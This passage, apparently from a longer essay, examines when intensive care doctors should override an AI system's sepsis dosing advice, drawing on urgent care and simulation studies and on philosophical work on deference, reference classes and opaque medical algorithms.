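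|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary | 40.8% | 9.2% | 82% |
| Respiratory | 15.9% | 11.7% | 58% |
| Vaginal | 14.4% | 14.4% | 50% |

A doctor who knew only the overall 65% would trust the system too little on urinary infections and perhaps too much on vaginal symptoms. The second claim is less certain because the figure for vaginal symptoms comes from about 32 visits.

The conditions of use may also differ from those of the test. The urgent care system withheld its detailed advice when its confidence about the urgency of a case was low, which happened in 133 of the 639 visits with complete records. Zeltzer and colleagues excluded those visits, as well as visits for complaints outside five groups of symptoms. If a clinic set the same software to give advice on every visit, it would have no measurement of how well the software performed on the added visits. In intensive care, the difference in conditions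 could be as small as a new brand of monitor or a laboratory that reports its results an hour later than before.

### Choosing a reference class

It is hard to correct for both problems by looking up the system's record for patients like this one, in conditions like these, because the woman belongs to several groups: patients with sepsis, patients over 80, patients with urinary infections and patients with failing kidneys. The system may have a different record in each group. Philosophers call the choice among such groups the reference class problem. John Venn described it in 1876 with the example of a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, whose chance of reaching 61 depends on whether one counts him among Englishmen or among people with tuberculosis.

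The narrowest group may contain too few cases for a reliable estimate. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 past disagreement cases, of which nine involved women over 80 with urinary sepsis and failing kidneys. If the AI was right in six of the nine, its true rate in that group could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%. A wider group gives a more precise estimate, but its patients resemble her less. Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues (2020), in *Using Group Data for Individual Patients*, note that evidence-based medicine has traditionally applied the result for a whole trial population to each patient, partly because splitting a trial by one characteristic at a time is unreliable. They recommend methods that take several characteristics into account together.

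Those methods still require someone to choose the characteristics, and the choice affects the answer. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) draws on comparisons of intensive care scoring systems that gave the same patient different risks of death. Treating the probability as a personal degree of belief doesn't avoid the problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this interpretation has its own version of it, as do the other main interpretations. Devanesan (2023) argues similarly in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that the difficulty in medicine is deciding which facts about the patient should count, whichever interpretation of probability is correct.

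Hospitals are in a better position than individual doctors to deal with this problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that nobody can measure one person's probability, but that data on a large group can prove a model wrong if its predictions for the group don't match what happened. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions but cannot solve it for a single individual. So a hospital can check its system's predictions in many overlapping groups and correct the system where its predictions are wrong. This gives doctors a better starting estimate, but they must still judge whether a particular patient is an exception.

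### What the doctor knows and the AI doesn't

The best reason to override the AI is information it lacks. In the urgent care study, doctors often did better because the patient's story changed between the AI's questionnaire and the video call, or because they could see something on camera, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye. Campagner and colleagues call these "broken leg" cases, a term from the psychologist Paul Meehl. In his example, a formula predicts whether a man will go to the cinema but has no data on the leg he has just broken.

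Only some private facts are strong enough to justify overriding the AI. In the first example, the odds that the AI was right in a disagreement were 18 to 8, or 2.25 to 1. To reverse those odds, a fact must be more than 2.25 times as common in disagreements where the AI is wrong as in those where it is right. If the AI is right in 75% of disagreements, the fact must be more than three times as common. Suppose the doctor finds that the sensor measuring the woman's blood pressure has been mounted too high, so that her recorded 84/50 is falsely low. The system would have recommended a large dose because of that reading, and such a fault could easily be twenty times as common when the AI is wrong. An impression that she is frailer than most 84-year-olds might be only slightly more common when the AI is wrong, which would not be enough to reverse the odds.

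If the clinicians in the test examined their patients, the starting figure already accounts for the information that clinicians usually have and the AI lacks. They could also see who looked frail, and the AI was still right in most disagreements. To justify overriding it, a doctor needs stronger evidence than clinicians usually get from seeing a patient. If the tested clinicians had only written notes, as in the Harvard emergency study, the figure may overstate how often the AI is right on a ward, where doctors can examine the patient.

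Private information can also distort what the system learned, as unrecorded frailty did in the high-dose example. Similarly, *Assessing the properties of patient-specific treatment effect estimates from causal forest algorithms* warns that if doctors gave a treatment mainly to patients who looked likely to benefit, its estimated effect will be too high for others in the same group, possibly including this woman.

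A doctor's confidence is a weaker reason to override the AI than a specific fact about the patient. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure in each of 100 cases and is right in exactly 90. The AI contradicts the doctor in eight of the ten mistaken cases and in four of the 90 correct ones. The doctor's 90% confidence is justified before seeing the AI's advice, but the doctor is right in only four of the 12 cases where the AI disagrees.

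*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. It covers fixed rules for turning several forecasters' probabilities into a yes-or-no decision, where each forecaster's probabilities are accurate on average. Any rule that doesn't essentially always defer to the same forecaster will, in some settings, do worse than the least accurate of them. The one exception is that the rule can follow another forecaster who is completely certain, because no further information could change a certainty that is accurate. This gives some support to letting the AI's advice stand except where the doctor sees an obvious error. But the theorem assumes that nobody knows how the forecasters' errors are related, so a hospital with good records of past disagreements could do better.

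### Small gains and rare disasters

So far every mistake has counted the same, but a dose that stops the heart is much worse than one that is slightly too low. The AI's average advantage in patient outcomes depends on both how often it does better than clinicians and how much better it does, so it can have better outcomes on average and still seriously harm a few patients.

Suppose that in 100 disagreement cases, the AI's dose raises the chance of survival by two percentage points for 95 patients and lowers it by 20 points for the other five. Following the AI every time saves an expected 1.9 lives and loses one, a net gain of 0.9. A clinician who could identify those five patients and override the AI only for them would raise the gain to 1.9. A system could also be slightly worse than doctors in most disagreements and still do better on average because of a few large successes. The fact that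 the AI is usually wrong in disagreements would then be a bad reason to override it.

In the urgent care study, the AI also made fewer serious errors. Its plans were potentially harmful in 2.8% of visits, compared with 4.6% for the doctors' plans. Only the doctor's plan was potentially harmful in about 3% of visits, and only the AI's in about 1%. A doctor's check on the AI is meant to catch the errors in that 1%, and whether it is worth having depends on how much good advice the doctor also rejects.

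### When a veto pays

Compare two policies. Under one, clinicians follow every recommendation. Under the other, they may veto any they distrust and give their own dose. Let u be the share of recommendations that are unsafe, H the harm a patient avoids when a clinician stops an unsafe one, and B the benefit a patient loses when a clinician stops a safe one. With the Imperial doctors' stop rates, 83% for unsafe advice and 29% for safe, the veto does more good than harm if:

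0.83 × u × H > 0.29 × (1 − u) × B

Rearranged, H ÷ B must be greater than 0.35 × (1 − u) ÷ u.

If 5% of recommendations are unsafe, then out of every 100 the clinicians stop about 4 unsafe ones and 28 safe ones. The veto pays only if preventing one harm is worth more than about 6.6 times the benefit lost by one needless stop. The threshold changes greatly with the share of unsafe advice:

| Unsafe advice | Unsafe stopped, per 100 | Safe stopped, per 100 | Veto pays if H ÷ B is above | AI better on average if H ÷ B is below |
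|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 29 | 35 | 99 |
| 5% | 4 | 28 | 6.6 | 19 |
| 33% | 27 | 19 | 0.7 | 2 |

The last row matches the simulation, where 76 of 228 recommendations were unsafe. When that much advice is dangerous, almost any veto is worth having. But no hospital would knowingly install such a system, and the same doctors with the same stop rates could do net harm by vetoing a safer system's advice.

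The last column gives the upper limit on H ÷ B for an AI that is better than the clinicians on average. Above that limit, the harm from unsafe advice would outweigh the benefit of the safe advice. An AI that is better on average therefore still needs a veto when H ÷ B lies between the two thresholds. In every row the lower threshold is 35% of the upper one, so a veto is worthwhile if unsafe advice would undo more than about 35% of the good that the safe advice does.

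In the example of small gains and rare disasters, H is 20 percentage points of survival and B is two, so their ratio is ten. If 5% of the advice is unsafe, that ratio is above the threshold of 6.6, and the veto saves about 0.3 lives per 100 recommendations. If only 1% is unsafe, the threshold rises to 35, and the same veto loses about 0.4 lives per 100.

A doctor worried about being sued might use a different threshold. In *Explainability matters*, Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) calculate when agreeing with an unexplained system, which they call the "Oracle", is in a doctor's legal interest. The calculation does not include the patient's benefit. In their model, a doctor who follows wrong advice shares the blame with the manufacturer, while one who rejects correct advice bears all of it. If sharing the blame halves the doctor's liability, agreeing is legally safer whenever the system is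 right more than a third of the time.

The break-even figures for patients depend on several assumptions, and the 83% is probably the most generous. It comes from deliberately extreme doses, so, as Festor and colleagues acknowledge, it may overestimate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. If doctors stopped only half of a subtler set of harmful doses, the threshold at 5% would rise from 6.6 to 11. The simulation was also small, and taking the two stop rates at opposite ends of their 95% confidence intervals puts that threshold anywhere from 4.4 to 9.4. Doctors may also be less alert when one recommendation in 100 is unsafe than when one in three is.

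The value of B is even less certain, because a "safe" dose could still be worse than the doctor's own. If most of the safe recommendations that doctors stopped were worse, the needless stops did little or no harm, and a veto is worthwhile at much lower ratios. If doctors mostly stopped unfamiliar doses that would have been better than their own, each stop lost more than the average benefit, and the thresholds in the table are too low. The simulation had no patient outcomes, so it can't show which is the case.

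## Whether a good record is reason enough to follow unexplained advice

No sepsis trial has yet shown that patients live longer when doctors follow a dosing system, but suppose a large trial had shown this for one system. The doctor treating the 84-year-old woman has looked for a fact that the system might lack and found none. The doctor still thinks 0.09 micrograms of noradrenaline is right, and the system still recommends 0.75. If the woman's family asks why she should have the higher dose, the doctor can only answer that the system has a good record. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough reason to act and, if it is, what should happen to the doctor's own reasons.

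### Treatments that nobody can explain

The best-known case for accepting unexplained advice comes from the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that critics hold AI to a standard that medicine doesn't meet. An engineer can explain why a bridge needs a beam of a certain thickness, but doctors understand the body far less completely than engineers understand loads and materials. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for decades without a settled explanation. They were right to do so because patients improved. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, opposes most uses of unexplained AI but treats London's point as the best objection to that position.

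London also points out how often medical explanations have been wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but trials showed they were mistaken. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A that were supposed to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements had more cancer and more deaths. Doctors could explain both treatments, but the explanations did not help the patients. London concludes that hospitals should demand careful tests of accuracy, and that choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it will lead to more deaths.

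Human judgement can be just as opaque. A doctor who adjusts a dose for a frail patient draws on years of remembered cases and often can't say exactly why they chose that dose. The intensive care doctors in the Imperial simulation chose widely different doses for identical patients. Presumably all of them could have given reasons, so being able to give a reason is weak evidence that a dose is right.

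London's argument gives a sepsis system less support than it seems to, because he mostly defends systems that diagnose or predict. One of his examples is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and ranked patients with asthma as *less* likely to die than others. The ranking was accurate, but only because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Anyone who took the ranking to mean that these patients needed less care would have put them in danger. London's remedy is to use a system only for the task it has been tested on. A recommended dose is a claim about cause and effect, in this case that this woman will do better on 0.75 micrograms than on 0.09. By London's standard, then, the evidence has to come from patients who actually received the recommended doses, and a retrospective estimate like the AI Clinician's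 wouldn't be enough.

### Judging a system from the outside

If nobody can follow a system's calculations, its users need some other way to decide whether it is reliable. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, propose one that they call computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. (Most people trust their eyesight on these terms.) Durán and Jongsma imagine a program, dose-AI, that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Staff are justified in trusting its doses if the program is reliable, and four kinds of evidence can show that it is:

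- **Verification and validation.** The program solves its equations correctly, and its results match data from the world.
- **Robustness.** The results survive changes to the model and are not a by-product of one arbitrary assumption.
- **History.** Similar programs, built and run in similar ways, have worked or failed in the past.
- **Expert knowledge.** People who know the field have examined the program and its results.

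They don't think explanations can replace this evidence. A tool that displays the factors behind a recommendation is a second algorithm, and the doctor would need reasons to trust it too. They count such tools as a further sign of reliability, but not a sufficient one.

The AI Clinician does poorly on these four tests. Its validation relied on a method that can give bad rules a high score, and a similar system changed most of its advice after retraining from a different random starting point. Hardly any systems of this kind have a history of use on patients. The experts disagree, and their knowledge is an awkward test anyway for a system meant to improve on what they do.

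An AI system's reliability can also vary between hospitals. Durán and Jongsma mention Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for advising on cancer treatment, whose reliability differed between the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A doctor at a third hospital could not have inferred much from either record.

Even a reliable result does not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Doctors who accept the same prediction can still disagree about the safest response. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of this case for trust compelling but still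 see reasons for fear, the first being that someone can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it.

A dosing system hides that gap because it outputs an action rather than a prediction, and somebody has already decided what the action is meant to achieve. High doses of noradrenaline can reduce blood flow to the fingers and toes so much that a patient loses them. A system rewarded only for survival, like the AI Clinician, gives no weight to that loss. Its survival record could be excellent and still leave out something the woman cares about.

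### A tested drug and a tested system

Chan replies to London that lithium is not unexplained in the way AI advice is. A doctor who prescribes it knows what condition the patient has, who took part in the trials, and how many participants improved. These facts connect the evidence to the patient. An AI system might combine fragments of many datasets and recommend a drug for a condition in which nobody has tried it. The doctor could look up the drug's trials, but they would be about a different illness.

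Chan therefore allows unexplained AI in two situations. In the first, the doctor uses it as a "co-pilot" that draws attention to an option, then independently confirms that the option is a good one. In the second, the patient is so ill that there is little to lose. The woman's case fits neither very well. Her doctor can't confirm that 0.75 micrograms is better. And although she is gravely ill, she has a good deal to lose, because she has not yet had the ordinary treatment, which might save her.

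Good evidence supports noradrenaline in septic shock, so the objection about untested uses applies here only to the dose. A supporter of the system could also reply that the trial tested the system itself. Doctors followed its advice, including its odd advice, and more patients lived. On this view, the system is like a drug that the hospital has tested for sepsis.

That reply works for the system as a whole but not for each recommendation. Treated patients in a lithium trial all get the same drug, whereas patients in a trial of a dosing system get many different treatments, some of them rare. Even if 6,000 patients received the AI Clinician's advice and were spread evenly across its 750 patient states on entering the trial, each state would have only eight. Eight patients are too few to show whether the advice for their state helps or kills, and the trial as a whole could succeed while the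 advice for a few dozen states did harm. The doctor would have good evidence for following the system as a general policy, but almost none for giving a particular dose to a particular sort of patient.

Some ethicists conclude that a good record is never enough. Holm (2023) contrasts the Validation View, on which doctors may use an opaque system if it has passed the established tests for safety and reliability, with the Explanation View, on which they must also have access to an explanation of why it produced its output. Holm defends the Explanation View. A more practical argument for reasons is that doctors can use them. *Critical Engagement* describes how doctors could assess a system's reasons as they would a colleague's, and correct their own judgement where the reasons are good. Explanations that worked this way would help doctors judge whether the advice is right in a particular case,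 which an average record doesn't show. Experiments would have to establish whether real explanations do this.

### Acting without knowing

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that a doctor who relies on an opaque system does not *know* that its output is true, even when it is true and the doctor has evidence that the system is reliable. In their example, an opaque system predicts the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. The system might be malfunctioning, the doctor cannot check its output, and much depends on the answer. They argue that if the prediction turns out to be right, the doctor was lucky to believe something true and therefore did not know it.

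This rests on a condition philosophers call safety, which says that a person knows something only if their belief could not easily have been false. Someone who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time has a true belief but does not know the time. Schmidt and colleagues apply their own version of the condition, Safety*, from the doctor's perspective. As far as the doctor can tell, the AI might be like the stopped clock.

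One reply is that it may be too demanding to insist on full transparency before trusting an AI system, because all reasoning from past cases to new ones can go wrong, including reasoning by humans. Peters (2024) makes this point about AI in science in *Living with Uncertainty*, but it also applies to hospitals. A doctor who reads a potassium level off a laboratory report hasn't checked the machine either. Schmidt and colleagues could answer that a doctor who doubts the potassium result can send a second sample. Running the dosing system again would catch a temporary fault but not a mistake in what it had learned.

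Even if they are right that the woman's doctor doesn't know 0.75 micrograms is the better dose, giving it isn't necessarily wrong. The doctor doesn't know that 0.09 is better either, so a rule against giving any dose without knowing it to be the best would forbid both, and giving no noradrenaline could kill her. Doctors treating sepsis routinely start antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the bacteria. They need good grounds for thinking that one option has better prospects than the others, and a trial could provide those. The doctor could even *know* that patients do better on average when doctors follow the system, and act on that.

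The possibility of a malfunction matters more for some recommendations than for others, though. Take some invented figures. A system malfunctions once in every 200 recommendations. When it is working, it recommends eight times the doctor's dose for one patient in 1,000. When it is malfunctioning, it does so half the time. Out of 200,000 recommendations:

| | Recommendations | Eight times the doctor's dose |
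|---|---|---|
| Working | 199,000 | 199 |
| Malfunctioning | 1,000 | 500 |

The system works properly 99.5% of the time, but malfunctions cause more than 70% of the eightfold doses it recommends. A recommendation to double the dose would be much less suspicious if a working system often made it. A trial's average result would have included the harm from such faults, but wouldn't show which recommendations they affected. The worry about luck is therefore a reason to check for a fault before giving a startling dose, and to watch the patient closely afterwards. It is a much weaker reason to refuse a modest change from a system with a good record.

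### Replacing one's own reasons

A doctor who gives the AI's record some weight must still decide what to do with their own reasons for 0.09 micrograms. One answer is preemption, the view that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons rather than be added to them. On this view, the doctor should set those reasons aside.

The philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea for political and legal authority. Two neighbours who take a dispute to an arbitrator agree to accept the decision. The arbitrator has already considered their reasons, so if they then weighed the decision against those same reasons, there would have been little point in asking. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from actions to beliefs. Popowicz quotes her condition in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice* that an authority's belief is a reason that replaces one's others and "is not simply added to them". Arnon Keren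 reaches a similar position by thinking about trust. On his account, trusting someone partly means no longer guarding against the chance that they are wrong. A doctor who accepts the system's advice only after recalculating every dose is not trusting it in this sense.

The main support for preemption is the track-record argument. Applied to a clinician and an AI system, it goes like this:

1. On questions of this kind, the system is right more often than the clinician.
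2. If the clinician weighs their own reasons along with the system's verdict, those reasons either change the decision or leave it as it was.
3. If they leave it as it was, weighing them achieved nothing.
4. If they change it, the clinician has moved away from the more reliable party, and so is less likely to be right.
5. The clinician therefore does best by setting those reasons aside.

The argument also applies to partial deference. Popowicz gives the example of an authority who is 78% confident of something that the other person doubts. A doctor who put the chance at 40% and split the difference would arrive at 59%, which is by assumption a worse estimate than 78%.

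Step 4 is the weak step because it applies the two parties' overall accuracy to whichever cases the clinician picks out. In the earlier example of 26 disagreements among 100 patients, always following the AI got 90 patients right, and ten well-chosen overrides raised the total to 92. If the doctor picks the ten at random, only about three will be right, and the total falls to about 86. The track-record argument holds for someone who chooses when to disagree with an authority no better than at random, as a patient might with a specialist. Whether it holds for an intensive care doctor depends on how well that doctor chooses which advice to override.

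Popowicz reports another common complaint, that preemption alienates people from their own reasons. The doctor still has a reason for the low dose but must not let it affect what the doctor believes. Zagzebski accepts that people must choose between having more true beliefs and having beliefs that reflect all their evidence, and she chooses more true beliefs. The problem is less serious for a doctor than it sounds, because a doctor can follow advice without believing it. The woman's doctor could set the pump to 0.75 micrograms, continue to think that 0.09 would have been better, and write that down. The advice would then preempt only the doctor's action, and the doctor's opinion would remain available if the patient got worse or if someone later wanted to compare it with the advice.

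### Deferring by default

Wolkenstein applied this debate to medical AI in 2024 and suggested that much of people's distrust of opaque algorithms is a fear of preemption. They suppose that accepting the algorithm as an authority would oblige them to disregard all their other reasons, which seems irresponsible in a matter of life and death. But preemption is probably false, so nobody has to do this, and the distrust loses its basis. Wolkenstein adds, however, that the arguments against preemption are also arguments for remaining somewhat cautious, so some distrust is healthy.

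Whether a good record is reason enough to follow unexplained advice depends on the situation. If a person has no prior opinion, it is fairly safe to accept the verdict of a system that has proved itself. If they have one and the system agrees, the agreement is additional evidence, even if both relied on the same facts. If the system disagrees, they have to weigh its verdict against their own, and they should require more assurance before trusting it when the stakes are higher. Either a human or another algorithm could watch for errors. Wolkenstein acknowledges having no evidence that fear of preemption drives distrust. The larger gap for the woman's doctor is the lack of guidance on how much weight to give each opinion when the doctor and the system disagree.

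Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that the usual objections to preemption, or replacing one's own reasons with an authority's judgment, are stronger when the authority is a machine. Human experts may hesitate or contradict themselves when a case is beyond their knowledge, but an AI system can be wrong without any such sign. Users who know the system's record may also assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. Finally, doctors who defer to a human expert usually get other reasons in return for their own, but an opaque system provides none.

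Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which the AI's output is one reason among the user's others, though often a heavy one. He turns this into a procedure. The user withholds or reconsiders deference on any of four grounds, and otherwise defers. Here is what each might look like for the 84-year-old:

| Ground for withholding deference | Example |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself | The trial excluded patients over 80 |
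| There are signs of bias or recurring error | The system has recommended sudden jumps in vasopressor for several patients this month |
| A comparably reliable authority disagrees | A second system with an equally good record recommends 0.12 micrograms |
| The clinician has evidence that the AI probably did not consider | The blood pressure sensor sits too high |

This list is useful, and a doctor could run through it in a minute, but some of it is harder to apply than it looks. The first ground raises the reference class problem, because somebody has to decide whether "adults with sepsis" is a single domain or whether old people with failing kidneys belong in a separate one. The third doesn't cover the treating doctor's own disagreement, since the system is assumed to be more reliable than the doctor.

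The fourth ground is almost always present to some degree, because any doctor who has examined a patient has seen something that isn't in the record. If every such observation justified an override, doctors would rarely defer to the AI. Many bedside impressions are too weak to make the doctor more likely than the AI to be right. Lange's wording allows for this, because a weak fact could be a reason to reconsider the advice without being a reason to reject it.

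The procedure also lacks a fifth ground for overriding the system, that the output would be very unusual for a system in working order. In the woman's case, the only warning sign is the size of the dose. She may be well within the validated domain, the system may have no history of such errors, and there may be nobody else to ask. None of the four existing grounds clearly applies, so a doctor following the procedure would defer. Yet with the invented malfunction figures, an eightfold dose was itself strong evidence of a fault. The fifth ground would cover this case, provided the hospital knew how often the system made such recommendations when it was working.

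### How different this is from preemption

Defenders of preemption could accept most of Lange's list. If the question lies outside the system's domain, or the system keeps making the same mistake, it isn't an authority on that question, so preemption doesn't apply. If two equally good authorities disagree, neither one's advice can simply replace the user's reasons. Raz himself allowed that an authority's ruling might not bind people if it was clearly wrong, meaning they could see the mistake without going through all the reasoning again.

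Suppose a doctor has the same information as the system, reads it differently, and finds none of the four grounds. Under Lange's procedure, this doctor should defer. The doctor's own reading of the case then has no effect on the decision, which is what preemption requires. On a strict total evidence view, it ought to have some effect, at least on the doctor's confidence in the dose. Lange's procedure is not quite consistent with his definition, because the definition adds the advice to the user's other reasons, while under the procedure the advice usually decides the matter alone.

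A doctor who gives some weight to both the system's dose and their own might choose a dose in between. This could easily be better than either if both were estimating the same quantity with independent errors, but the system's record covers only the doses it recommended, and nobody has tested the compromise. The woman's case is harder because each plan combines two treatments. Her doctor wants to give more fluid and little noradrenaline, while the system recommends almost no fluid and a lot of noradrenaline. These may be two coherent strategies with nothing sensible halfway between them, which is a reason to pick one.

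Two differences remain. The fourth ground allows clinicians to weigh their private information, which strict preemption would exclude. Clinicians who may have to withhold deference must also keep examining patients and thinking about them, whereas Keren's kind of trust would let them relax. Lange sees this as an advantage because doctors who stay involved are less likely to lose the skill of noticing when something is wrong. He also accepts that few current AI systems have proved reliable enough to earn deference.

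### An obligation to follow the better judge

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that doctors have a duty to defer to a source they know to be more knowledgeable, accurate and reliable than they are. A general practitioner who is unsure about a brain scan should adopt the specialist's reading. By the same logic, a specialist should adopt the reading of an AI system that outperforms specialists. The duty is *prima facie*, meaning that it holds unless something more important overrides it.

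Bjerring and Busch think that relying on unexplained advice because of its good record conflicts with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and decide together, and the patient has to understand enough to choose. They imagine a patient called Mary, for whom an opaque system recommends surgery to remove both breasts. She would much prefer hormone treatment, which the system ranks far lower. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each option but can't tell her why hormone treatment scores so badly in her case. The doctor therefore can't both follow the system with the better record and give Mary a proper explanation.

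Durán and Jongsma are less worried because they blame the threat to patients' choices on systems that output a single answer. They would have the system rank several suitable treatments and list their risks, so that doctor and patient can discuss them. That would help Mary choose according to her values, but it wouldn't answer her question about the ranking, and a patient who can't find out why an option scored badly can't make a fully informed choice.

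The conflict is also milder in intensive care than in a cancer clinic. Mary has time to ask questions, and the answer will shape the rest of her life. The 84-year-old is drowsy and confused, and she needs a dose within minutes. Very few patients in her position discuss noradrenaline doses with anyone, whatever the source of the advice. It is also more doubtful that the obligation arises at all. Bjerring and Busch assume a future system that outperforms doctors and draws on all the available medical evidence. A sepsis system without access to what the doctor sees at the bedside doesn't meet that description, even if it does better on average. Its greater accuracy is a strong reason to follow its advice, but that reason weakens when the doctor has information the system lacks.

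A more sweeping argument, published in 2026, is that medical AI is not an epistemic authority at all. It starts from Popowicz's account, in which experts get their authority from taking part in a practice with its own methods for answering questions. On this view, medicine looks for causes it can establish empirically, while AI finds statistically accurate correlations. The conclusion is that AI can't share medicine's authority because it doesn't use medicine's method, and that doctors should treat it as one useful tool among many until medicine finds a way to accommodate the difference.

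The argument is persuasive for systems like the AI Clinician, where the evidence can't separate the effect of a dose from the effect of how doctors chose which patients received it. It is less persuasive for a system that has succeeded in a randomised trial. Medicine uses such trials to establish causes, and this one would show that following the system causes more patients to survive, even if nobody could say how. Doctors accept that kind of evidence for lithium. Calling the system a tool also doesn't settle when doctors should overrule it if it chooses doses better than they do.

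### If clinicians weigh evidence badly

A doctor who gave every piece of evidence its proper weight would never do worse on average by having more of it, and would defer to the AI whenever that was best. Real doctors may not weigh evidence this well. London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, says that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction and underrate statistical methods, despite robust evidence that those methods often do better.

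If that is true of a hospital's doctors, the total evidence view may be bad advice for them even if it describes how an ideal doctor would think, because they would give their own impressions too much weight and the system's record too little. They would probably misapply Lange's fourth ground most, since an overconfident doctor can always find something the system "didn't consider". A doctor who overrides the system in ten of the 26 disagreements and is right in only four of those ten gets 88 patients right, two fewer than by always following the system. Such a doctor would do better to act as if preemption were true, even if it is false.

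The opposite weakness is also possible, because doctors who are too impressed by the system may never use the exceptions, and the fourth ground would then protect nobody.

A hospital could guard against doctors' overconfidence by making the exceptions stricter than Lange does. For example, it could accept an override only if the doctor can name a specific fact, such as the badly placed sensor, that the system lacked and that would change the dose. This rule would block overrides based on a vague sense that a dose is wrong, including some good ones, since experienced doctors sometimes notice that a patient is in trouble before they can say why. Whether the rule is worth adopting depends on how often those unexplained suspicions are right, which is an empirical question.

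## How well clinicians tell good recommendations from bad ones

A hospital that lets doctors override an AI system on an unexplained suspicion relies on those suspicions being right often enough. For sepsis doses, the most direct evidence is the Imperial experiment, in which Festor and colleagues made up recommendations and watched how intensive care doctors responded to them.

### The Imperial experiment

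Each of the 38 doctors did a simulated ward round of six patients with sepsis. The room contained a mannequin they could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the bedside nurse. After assessing a patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour and said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague (or a second opinion, if they were senior themselves). Then the AI's recommended doses appeared on a screen, and the doctor answered the same questions again. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

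Every doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, for a total of 152 safe and 76 unsafe across 228 trials. The first was always safe so that the doctors would begin with some trust in the system. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones (21% to 37%). That is about 63 unsafe doses and 44 safe ones, so about four in ten of their stops were of doses that the researchers considered safe.

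People often quote a higher figure from the paper's abstract, that clinicians rejected 92% of the unsafe advice. This figure includes cases where doctors would have let the dose through but asked for senior help. Counting those cases as rejections assumes that the senior colleague would have stopped the dose, which is plausible, but the experiment recorded only the request. The abstract compares the 92% with a 29% rejection rate for safe advice that leaves out requests for help. Doctors asked for help after 36% of the safe recommendations. Counting those requests would raise the 29% to between 36% and 65%, depending on how often doctors both stopped the dose and asked for help.

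Junior doctors, with less than five years in intensive care, stopped 79% of the unsafe doses and senior doctors 83%, a difference that could easily be chance. (The two figures average slightly less than the overall 83%, so one of them is probably slightly wrong.) The gap was much larger for second opinions, which juniors wanted 70% of the time and seniors 28%. If requests for a second opinion count as catches, the juniors' figure rises to 94% and the seniors' to 91%. Doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of trials before seeing any recommendation and in 57% after seeing an unsafe one.

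In one of each doctor's two unsafe trials, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Only two of the 38 doctors changed their minds, both juniors who had stopped an unsafe dose and then agreed to let it run. With so few doctors, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 18%. Scripted attempts are also a weak substitute for persuasion by a colleague the doctor has worked with for years.

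### Rejecting a dose and still moving towards it

Doctors changed their own prescription in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's. Their noradrenaline dose changed by an average of 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice. If the doctor treating the 84-year-old woman raised her dose by 0.08, it would nearly double, from 0.09 to 0.17, even though the doctor refused the AI's recommendation of 0.75.

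Unsafe doses were further from what doctors had planned, so a bigger shift in micrograms is unsurprising. To allow for this, Festor and colleagues calculated how far each doctor had moved as a share of the distance to the advice:

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

A doctor who ignores the advice scores 0 and one who adopts it scores 1. The woman's doctor, moving from 0.09 to 0.17, would score 0.12. Scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The doctors clearly distinguished the two when asked whether to stop a dose, but any distinction they made when adjusting their own doses was too small for a study of this size to detect. The doctors who shifted their doses most in response to unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for help, so a second person might have corrected some of the shift.

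Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half the doctors, showed them looking at the AI's screen more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. But they didn't look back more at the chart, the monitor or the patient. They seem to have recognised an extreme dose from what they already knew, without investigating why the system might have recommended it.

### Unsafe according to whom

Clinicians can recognize bad recommendations in this task because the researchers chose extreme doses that most clinicians would find inappropriate. The experiment therefore measured how often doctors agree with their peers in objecting to a dose. This is useful to know because a system with a faulty data feed could produce such doses, and these doctors would have let about one in six through.

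The dilemma depends instead on whether clinicians can tell better unfamiliar plans from worse ones. If a future trial proved that patients like the 84-year-old do best on 0.75 micrograms, stopping that dose would still count as correct under the Imperial scoring, and allowing it as a mistake. Likewise, stopping some of the 44 safe doses may have been good judgement.

Nobody knows the right dose for these patients, so there was no better standard for judging the recommendations. To measure properly how well clinicians tell good recommendations from bad ones, researchers have to choose a task with a known answer, such as a diagnosis, or invent a disease.

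### Clinicians and a real sepsis model

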